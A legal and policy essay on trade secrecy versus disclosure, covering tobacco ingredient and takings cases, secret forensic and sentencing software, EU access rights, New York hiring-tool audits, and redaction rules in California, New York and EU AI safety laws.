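In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in descending order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had spent millions of dollars on their recipes, and some had tried and failed to reverse engineer their competitors' products. They argued that a full list for each brand would make copying much easier, and the state did not dispute this.

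In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the companies by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Torruella weighed the companies' expectations, the economic loss and the character of the government's action. He thought that the companies could reasonably expect secrecy, even though Massachusetts had never promised it, because state law had long protected trade secrets and other disclosure laws had generally not made full recipes public. The character of the action decided the matter for him, because the law would destroy the secrets completely, while its word "could" set a very low standard for the public benefit. Texas collected full lists in confidence and Minnesota published the use of particular harmful substances, and he saw no evidence that Massachusetts needed more. He also thought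 that a long list might make the dangerous ingredients harder to notice among entries such as sugar and cocoa.

Judge Selya thought that a reasonable expectation of secrecy was enough to decide the case. Judge Lipez, in dissent, objected that the law did not require the state to publish whole recipes. The state might have named only the harmful ingredients, which would have damaged the companies far less, and they could have challenged each disclosure at the time. His objection seems sensible, and Judge Torruella's own remarks about Minnesota support it.

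Massachusetts had also argued that the companies could avoid disclosure by leaving the state's market, just as Monsanto could have decided not to register a pesticide. Torruella replied that a registration is a special benefit, whereas selling a legal product is an ordinary right that the state may not make conditional on giving up property. The Supreme Court later reasoned similarly in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a requirement that raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The Court held that selling raisins is not a special government benefit, and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. A court reviewing an AI disclosure law would have to decide whether selling a frontier model is more like selling a pesticide or selling raisins. A licensing system would make the comparison with pesticides easier.

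The court left in place an order stopping Massachusetts from enforcing the ingredient rules, which seems to conflict with *Monsanto*. The court explained in a footnote that an injunction is not normally available for a taking, but that the state had failed to raise the point on appeal. The case is therefore poor evidence that the Constitution forbids such laws outright rather than requiring states to pay.

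### Would exempting trade secrets now block stricter laws later?

Several American AI transparency laws and bills let developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents that they have to publish. Hattingh warns that this could tie legislators' hands, and the argument has four steps:

1. Trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause.
2. Forcing a company to publish them can be a taking if it reasonably expected to keep them secret.
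3. A law that always exempts trade secrets encourages AI developers to expect this.
4. A state that later wanted to require disclosure would therefore have a harder time.

*Monsanto* establishes that trade secrets can be property, but this protects only information that meets the legal test for a trade secret. A record showing that a filter was off for eleven months would probably fail that test, so a state could require its publication no matter how many exemptions the state had granted before.

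The link between expectations and takings is also sound, at least for secrets that already exist. *Monsanto* makes it much weaker for information that a company submits after the rules change, in return for a government benefit. This matters in a fast-moving field, where a training method that a developer invented under the old law might be very valuable when a stricter law takes effect but may be obsolete a few years later.

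The claim that an exemption creates a reasonable expectation of secrecy is the most doubtful. In *Monsanto* the government had guaranteed that it would not disclose data it already held. An exemption in an AI law only allows a developer to leave something out of a document, and does not limit what a later legislature may demand. Torruella's opinion helps Hattingh more, because it treated lenient disclosure laws as part of the background that made the expectation reasonable. But under that approach AI developers may already have the expectation from ordinary trade secret law, and one more exemption would strengthen it only slightly.

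A stricter law would then probably be somewhat harder to pass, because the state might have to pay. Hattingh acknowledges that a taking need not invalidate the law if the state offers a way to seek compensation. But the amount owed for a leading developer's best training method could be enormous, and fear of having to pay it might deter a legislature even if the developer's case was weak. Compensation for publishing test results should be small, since the state would owe nothing for sales lost because of poor results.

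So the danger is real but overstated, and legislators can easily reduce it by stating in the law that an exemption is not a promise and that they may require disclosure later. Hattingh proposes a stronger rule, that developers may not redact a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. This standard is more demanding than the "could" that troubled Torruella, because it requires disclosure only when the public needs the information. A developer might still challenge the rule, but would find it harder to argue that it had no warning.

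### Compelled speech

Companies can also object that a disclosure law forces them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts most readily accept laws that require plain facts about a product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have extended this standard to some health and safety disclosures, though they disagree about its limits.

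Hattingh thinks this objection is less likely to succeed than a takings claim if the law requires companies to disclose only factual commercial information reasonably related to safety. A monitor's miss rate fits that description well. A law that made developers say whether they think their models might cause a catastrophe would be more vulnerable, because the answer is a contested judgement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech and extremism, because this went beyond facts about a commercial product. xAI has since raised both the speech objection and a takings claim against a California law on training data.

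## Algorithms in courts, public services and hiring

When software helps to decide a prison sentence, a dismissal or a job application, the person affected often wants to examine it, but the company that made it may refuse because the software's workings are a trade secret. American courts have disagreed about when that refusal is acceptable. Under European law, a court or regulator decides, and New York City has tried requiring employers to commission audits.

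### Scores that nobody could check

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending by comparing a person with others who have similar records. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long. The judge nonetheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. His two sentences totaled six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

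Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, would not disclose how the program weighed its information, so Loomis argued that his sentence rested on evidence nobody could verify. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), writing for the state's Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, rejected this argument. Loomis could check the report's list of 21 questions and answers, which included 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had seen nothing that Loomis had not, and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

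This reasoning lets defendants challenge wrong inputs but not a bad formula. Loomis could have shown that COMPAS had counted an arrest twice, but not that it gave arrests too much weight. The judge knew no more than Loomis did, so neither of them could tell whether the score was accurate.

The court did require pre-sentence reports that use COMPAS to include written cautions that the weights are secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring. A judge who reads the caution about secrecy learns that information is missing, but not how much it matters.

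The news organisation ProPublica produced one of the studies behind the caution about race, and it did not need the formula to do so. It compared COMPAS scores with what later happened to defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed this finding. The study took data on about 10,000 people, which a single defendant could hardly have collected and analysed. The US Supreme Court asked for the government's views on *Loomis* but then declined to hear the case, according to Written Description (2017).

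Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the SAS Institute that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. Courthouse News Service reports that the district aimed to fire 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and that SAS would not show its algorithms to the teachers or even to the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this procedure was unfair. Teachers who were fired were entitled to enough detail about the reasons to show that the decision was a mistake, but they could not tell whether an error in the program had lowered their scores.

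The judge let SAS keep its formula secret, reasoning that a public body that cannot dismiss people fairly on the basis of a secret formula should stop doing so. The district then settled, and no outsider ever learned whether the algorithm worked. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the use of the scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

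### How a protective order works

A criminal court can't always avoid the problem by dropping the software, because the software may supply the main evidence. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police arrested Corey Pickett and found a revolver and a ski mask along the escape route. Some of the DNA on them was too scarce or too mixed for ordinary analysis. Prosecutors sent the data to a private company, Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program linked Pickett to both items.

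Programs of this kind report a likelihood ratio:

*LR* = Pr(*E* | the suspect contributed) / Pr(*E* | an unrelated person contributed instead)

Here *E* is the DNA data. A ratio of 1,000 means that the data would be 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA were in the sample than if it were not.

New Jersey had not used TrueAllele before, so a judge first had to decide whether scientists in the relevant fields generally accepted it. Pickett's lawyers asked to see the source code for that hearing. Cybergenetics offered an NDA, and the defence proposed a protective order, a court order that lets certain people use confidential material only for that case. The opinion in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) sets out both proposals.

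| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where and when the company chose, under supervision and on video | On a stand-alone computer from the company |
| Notes | Handwritten only, and surrendered to the company | Notes, excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Excluded experts | Developers of competing products, and anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in them | Developers of competing products, and anyone with a commercial or employment interest in them |
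| Penalty | Automatic liability of $1,000,000 | Civil and criminal sanctions for a wilful breach |

The trial judge refused the defence's request, but the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court reversed the decision. By then Cybergenetics had dropped its demand for the notes but still insisted on pen and paper. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, had argued that the defence didn't need the code, saying that reading the program's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The court took the estimate as proof that merely looking at the code would be useless, and that the expert had to be able to run and test it.

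Before a judge issues such an order in New Jersey, the defendant must show a particular need for the material. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including support from experts; how specific it is; how the court can protect the secret; and anything unusual about the case. The order then says who may see the material, where, and what they may copy. The expert examines it and reports to the court, and the lawyers file anything that reveals the secret under seal. The judge keeps the power to enforce the order. Anyone who breaks it can be guilty of contempt of court, and a lawyer can also lose the right to practise.

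The main difference between a protective order and an NDA is that the secret's owner cannot dictate the order's terms or walk away from the negotiation. For the same reason, protective orders might suit disputes over AI developers' evidence. The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court found no protective order with financial terms as harsh as those Cybergenetics wanted. It pointed to the Northern California federal court's model order for patent cases, in which the parties are often direct competitors. That order lets reviewers print parts of the source code and has no automatic fine.

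Prosecutors argued that the defence could judge TrueAllele from tests of its results, and that 18 courts had already refused to order access to the code. The judges found neither argument persuasive. Of 36 validation studies, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. Many of the earlier courts had relied on Perlin's testimony and then on one another's decisions, which the judges called a "house of cards". Tests also prove less for this software than for a breathalyser, because a laboratory can compare a breathalyser's readings with the alcohol in a blood sample, but nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for a mixed DNA sample.

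### The fault in New York's DNA software

The judges in *Pickett* relied heavily on the history of a similar program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). New York City's crime laboratory created FST and used it in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and 2017. Although the laboratory was a public body, it called the code proprietary and for more than five years refused to let defence experts review it, even under a protective order.

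In 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the code to the lawyers of Kevin Johnson, whom prosecutors had charged with possessing two guns. The defence's experts found a function that was missing from every published description of the program. FST calculated a likelihood ratio for each of 15 locations in the genome and multiplied the ratios. The function discarded a location if the frequencies of the variants found there added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations.

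Discarding a location can change how strong the evidence looks. Suppose 14 locations together give a ratio of 200, and the last one gives 0.1 because the DNA there points away from the suspect. The combined ratio is 20, which the laboratory would call "moderate" support for the prosecution. Without the last location it is 200, or "strong" support. The function could also discard evidence against a suspect, so it did not harm every defendant.

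Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, ran the program with and without the function on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The function discarded data in 104 (24%) of them. In further tests on people whose DNA was not in the samples, it skewed the results towards wrongly including them. The team, which included an expert who had reviewed the code for Johnson, found no sign that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage defendants. The laboratory had taken FST offline soon after introducing it in 2011 because of a mathematical problem, and had apparently added the function as a quick fix.

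The laboratory did not report the change to the state commission that had approved FST, saying the method was the same. It also did not repeat the full validation study, so the version the commission had approved was no longer in use. Relying on validation studies has this general weakness, because a program can change after it is tested. One of the groups supporting Pickett made the same complaint about TrueAllele. The laboratory continued to defend FST's results after replacing the program.

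Johnson's case also shows a serious limitation of protective orders. Caproni's order at first stopped the defence team from discussing the code with anyone else, so other defendants could not use what the experts had found. In October 2017 ProPublica persuaded Caproni to lift the order, as it recounts in *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. It then published the code, which allowed Matthews and colleagues to measure the function's effect. In 2022 a New Jersey appeals court allowed an appeal by Daniel Rochat, who was serving life for murder. The case involved DNA evidence from the same laboratory, which had analysed one sample with FST. Writing for the court, Geiger (2022) held that scientists did not generally accept either FST or the laboratory's method of testing tiny samples.

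### Should there be a trade secret privilege in criminal cases?

A privilege lets somebody withhold evidence that a court could otherwise demand, as lawyers may withhold what their clients tell them in confidence. Many American states recognise a privilege for trade secrets. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that it should not apply in criminal cases, and in an earlier draft she calls it "harmful, ahistorical, and unnecessary".

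Rebecca Wexler's "Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets" argues that courts should not recognize a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. The privilege can leave defendants unable to challenge the evidence against them, and it rewards companies for overclaiming secrecy. Courts developed it mostly in disputes between businesses and extended it to criminal trials only recently. Wexler also considers it unnecessary, because judges can already refuse irrelevant requests and issue protective orders, which companies accept when they sue each other. Defendants are also much less likely than business rivals to steal trade secrets. Members of Congress have put Wexler's proposal into a bill, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act.

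Companies reply that even a protected disclosure can leak, and that fewer firms will build forensic software if every defendant can demand the code. Any disclosure can leak, but the risk applies just as much to patent suits. The second claim is hard to test. According to Written Description, Natalie Ram, another legal scholar, argues that these technologies would attract enough innovation without trade secrecy. Developers might also gain from a favourable review, since it should make their program easier to defend in court.

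A better reply is that reading code is a poor way to find out whether software works. The developer of STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, had to correct faults that affected 60 criminal cases in Australia. The judges in *Pickett* cited this as a success for code review but conceded elsewhere in the opinion that testing had found the faults first. STRmix (2021) responded that experts had inspected its code three times under NDAs without finding any fault that affected its performance, although the code did contain some.

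Testing and code review seem to catch different mistakes. Testing can find faults that an expert reading thousands of lines would miss, and review can find an undisclosed function that nobody thought to test for. FST needed both, because the experts found the function by reading the code and Matthews's team measured its effect by running the program. The reply therefore shows that access to code is not enough, but it does not show that courts should refuse access.

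The right to inspect also achieves little if nobody uses it fully. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a murder case, defence experts said that a comprehensive review of STRmix was essential. Judge Marc Lemieux noted that none of them had completed one for the hearing and that they had only criticised the supporting documents. After twelve days of testimony and argument, he found the program reliable.

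New Jersey has not gone as far as Wexler would like. It keeps the trade secret privilege unless the privilege would conceal a fraud or cause an injustice, and it requires the defendant to show a need for the secret. This requirement can be circular, because the best evidence of a fault is often in the code the defendant hasn't seen. Pickett avoided this problem by pointing to faults in other companies' programs.

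### Who weighs the secret in Europe

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a person who faces a significant decision made entirely by a computer has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) how that right applies to a company that claims secrecy.

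A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet disclosed little, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result.

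If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. It must do this case by case, and national law may not set a blanket rule that protects the secret. Under a rule like this, Northpointe would have had to show a judge the weights it withheld in *Loomis*.

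The customer still learns about only one decision. They might find out that a higher income would have led to approval, but not whether the system makes more mistakes about women than about men. Checking that requires data on many people, which an individual request under Article 15 will not produce.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain that kind of data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data safe, and need it to study systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. The coordinator in the country where the platform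 is based then orders the platform to provide access.

The platform has 15 days to ask for a change to the order, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give the researcher suitable data, such as analysis on a secure server. The coordinator decides within another 15 days. A platform therefore can't refuse access just by calling the data secret, whereas Anthropic could refuse a parliamentary committee without offering any alternative.

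Researchers could begin applying for non-public data on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Early enforcement concerned the same article's simpler duty to let researchers use data that is already public. In October 2025 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers. Platforms that resist sharing public posts will presumably resist harder when asked for internal data, but these cases don't show how coordinators will treat a serious trade secrecy claim.

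### Audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants, but the law does not let applicants inspect the tool themselves. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, and divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law doesn't forbid using a tool that scores below it.

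The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that decides its recruiters merely take the score into account need not commission an audit or disclose that decision to anyone.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The study could not determine how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that posted no audit might not use such a tool, might have concluded that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring the rules. The paper calls this situation "null compliance".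 Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results had found a reason not to publish.

New York City did little to check whether companies complied with its law on hiring software. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, reports that the agency enforcing the law received only two complaints in the first two years. The agency mostly waited for complaints, although applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, and the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

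An affected person's right to inspect differs from this kind of audit mainly in who controls the inquiry. Pickett's lawyers chose their own expert, listed the documents they wanted, and could ask a judge to overrule the company. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether the law applies, and chooses and pays the auditor. An honest auditor can still produce a reassuring report, because the law requires the auditor to calculate only a few ratios. The auditor doesn't have to test whether the tool discriminates against disabled or older applicants, or how well it predicts who will do the job well.

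But audits can protect people who are unlikely to use a right to inspect. Pickett had public defenders, expert help and a murder charge that justified the effort, while somebody rejected for an office job is unlikely to hire a software engineer to find out why. A better audit law would require every employer that uses a screening tool to register it, including those that think they are exempt, and would let the city choose the auditor and the tests.

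## Redaction and secrecy in AI safety laws

California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety documents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Both laws let developers black out trade secrets before anyone outside the company reads them. The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator access to most of the evidence but gives the public access to very little.

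### What California lets developers withhold

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

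The developer may redact the published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Suppose the developer with the faulty monitor described earlier wants to hide its miss rate of one in five. Trade secrecy would be a weak justification, for the reasons already given, but the developer could argue that publishing the figure would help attackers. Its published report might then say that it had removed a performance figure for a security control to protect cybersecurity. Readers would know that a figure was missing but not how poorly the monitor performed.

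The developer might not need to redact anything, because SB 53 requires only a summary of the results, which the developer writes itself. It could state that the monitor catches most attempts and leave out the number. The duty to explain redactions would not apply, because the developer had removed nothing. The main limit on such wording is the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

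The right to redact explicitly covers only the developer's own trade secrets. Martinez (2025) points out that developers often license confidential information from other companies under NDAs and have to honour those agreements while complying with the law. A developer could probably still redact a supplier's trade secret, because revealing it might break trade secret law. It would have a weaker case for redacting information that only a contract protects.

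SB 53 has no procedure for challenging a redaction, and it gives no official a routine right to see the full text. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, for up to $1 million per violation. A document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant, and the unredacted text, which the developer must keep, would be the best evidence of the violation. But the Attorney General would first need a reason to suspect the redaction, perhaps a tip from an employee protected by the law's whistleblower rules. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped this requirement to address opponents' concerns.

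The summaries of internal risks and reports of critical safety incidents that developers send to California are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature's stated reason is that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year, excluding trade secrets.

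### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Its redaction clause, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches California's almost word for word, including the five-year rule. New York is stricter in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeated violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

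According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original RAISE Act would have let New York's Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol. The final text does not grant that access. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, which may require developers to send it their frameworks or publish more information. The office could therefore demand the full texts, though it probably could not remove a statutory right to redact.

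The final text also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal risk assessments submitted under section 1421 from freedom of information requests, but section 1422 is the one that requires developers to submit them. A journalist might argue that the exemption does not cover the assessments, although a court would probably read it as the legislature intended.

Both laws also face federal opposition. The National Law Review reports that President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, and no federal statute appears to have overridden either law by early December 2026. California does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action over a redaction.

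SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. So if a federal agency tested a model under a contract that kept the results confidential, the developer might not have to include those results in its California report.

### Hattingh's two repairs

Hattingh wrote in September 2025 about bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. Most of the criticisms still apply to the two laws described here.

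Hattingh objected that developers could redact whatever they considered necessary. The enacted laws require that a redaction actually be necessary, which a court could check, but nobody checks it before publication. The laws still set no standard for an adequate justification, and they still let a developer redact a genuine trade secret even if the public version makes no sense without it. The New York bill Hattingh read gave state officials the right to request the full text, but the enacted law does not. Hattingh thought the yearly audits in the Illinois and Michigan bills were the most promising safeguard, but neither California nor New York requires audits. The criticism gives too little credit to the rule that developers keep the full text for five years, which will make it harder for them to mislead a court about what they removed.

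The first fix is the public-interest exception mentioned earlier, for trade secrets that the public needs to know about. Hattingh suggests that legislators could add specific rules to this general one, such as always exempting model weights from disclosure and always requiring descriptions of testing techniques that readers need to judge whether the tests were adequate. Such exceptions have a precedent in California's environmental law, which already denies trade secret protection to some health and safety data.

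The second repair is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends its proposed redactions to the Attorney General with its reasons.
2. The Attorney General evaluates them against the legal standard.
3. If the Attorney General objects, the developer can respond and suggest another way to disclose the information.
4. The developer publishes the resulting version.

Legislators could make the review compulsory or optional, decide who bears the burden of proof, or assign the review to an independent body. Hattingh considers the first change more important because it would give developers early notice not to expect permanent secrecy, which would weaken a later takings claim.

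The second repair might do more in practice. The exception matters only for genuine trade secrets, and much of what readers want to know, such as a miss rate, would probably not legally qualify as one, but there is nobody to check. The exception also leaves the other grounds for redaction unchanged, so a developer could relabel a commercial secret as a danger to the public. Anthropic said it made its November redactions because the details could accelerate other AI developers, a reason that would fit either label. A reviewer would therefore need power over every ground for redaction, not only trade secrecy.

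The usual objection to reviewing redactions, that it takes too many people, applies less to AI than to chemicals, where EPA has a backlog of claims. Only a handful of AI companies are large enough to fall under these laws, and each publishes only a few documents a year. The harder problem for a state would be hiring reviewers who could tell a valuable training method from an ordinary one.

### Europe's regulator can ask for nearly everything

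The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Article 53 requires a developer to document how it trained and tested a model, including the test results, and to give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The developer cannot refuse because the documentation contains trade secrets. It must also publish a summary of the training data and give more information to companies that build products on the model, though it can withhold trade secrets from those companies.

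Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

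Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, officials and their experts may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The duty to protect trade secrets has an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing misconduct in the public interest.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security give the AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each of their most capable models. They publish only summaries, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, without having to explain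 each omission to readers. The Code may therefore give the public less information than California's law does, but it gives the regulator much more. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

People can use the EU's general rules on access to documents to request a report that the AI Office holds. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It isn't clear how that test would work alongside Article 78, and no public decision appears to have settled the question.

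### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

SB 53 exempts trade secrets, so it is hard for a developer to argue that the law destroys them. California's AB 2013 has no such exemption, and xAI has challenged it in court. Since January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether and why it cleaned the data.

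Training data can matter to a safety claim. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed it unless the developer discloses its data. A high-level summary would help only a little, because the developer might state in it that dangerous material had been filtered out but give nobody a way to check.

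xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Goodwin (2026), a law firm, sets out the argument. The quality and uniqueness of training data are central to a model's performance, so developers invest heavily in finding good data. Forcing a developer to publish what it found would take its property without compensation. xAI also argues that the law compels speech and is too vague.

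On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data transparency law while the case continued. According to PPC Land, Bernal held that xAI could sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. He also found that xAI had not shown that the law would expose any particular trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown how its own data or methods differed from its competitors'.

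The ruling did not end xAI's case. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as saying that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. xAI could still describe its secrets in more detail, under seal if necessary.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answered that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI still had not named a secret it would have to reveal. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever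 side wins.

The duty to publish remains in force, and xAI has posted a summary that names broad categories such as public internet data and material from third parties. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) called the law modest on its face. If the state accepts such a general summary, xAI will struggle to prove that it has lost a valuable secret, but readers will learn little about the training data.

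### What happens to secrets that the government holds

A developer that gives evidence to a US federal agency has to consider whether journalists and competitors can obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 of the Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency gets from outside government.

For decades, most federal courts held that information a company was required to submit was confidential only if disclosure would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked for the amount that each shop received from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where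 its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Three justices would also have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

Under the old test, a newspaper seeking the miss rate of the developer's faulty monitor could have argued that publishing it would not help a rival. After the ruling, the developer may need to show only that it keeps such figures private and that the agency promised to do the same. Exemption 4 can therefore cover information that would not legally qualify as a trade secret.

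Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about whether this requirement brings back a version of the competitive harm test. Congress can also write a stricter rule for a particular field, as it did for chemicals.

### The White House's testing framework

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to give the federal government early access to their most capable models. According to Mondaq, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Compliance is voluntary and the order rules out a licensing requirement, though Mondaq expects companies may find it risky to refuse.

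The White House decided not to publish the framework that explains how this works. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 4 August that only selected companies would know the details, and that several had travelled to Washington that day to review a draft. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government had not disclosed the framework's contents, the companies taking part or its legal basis.

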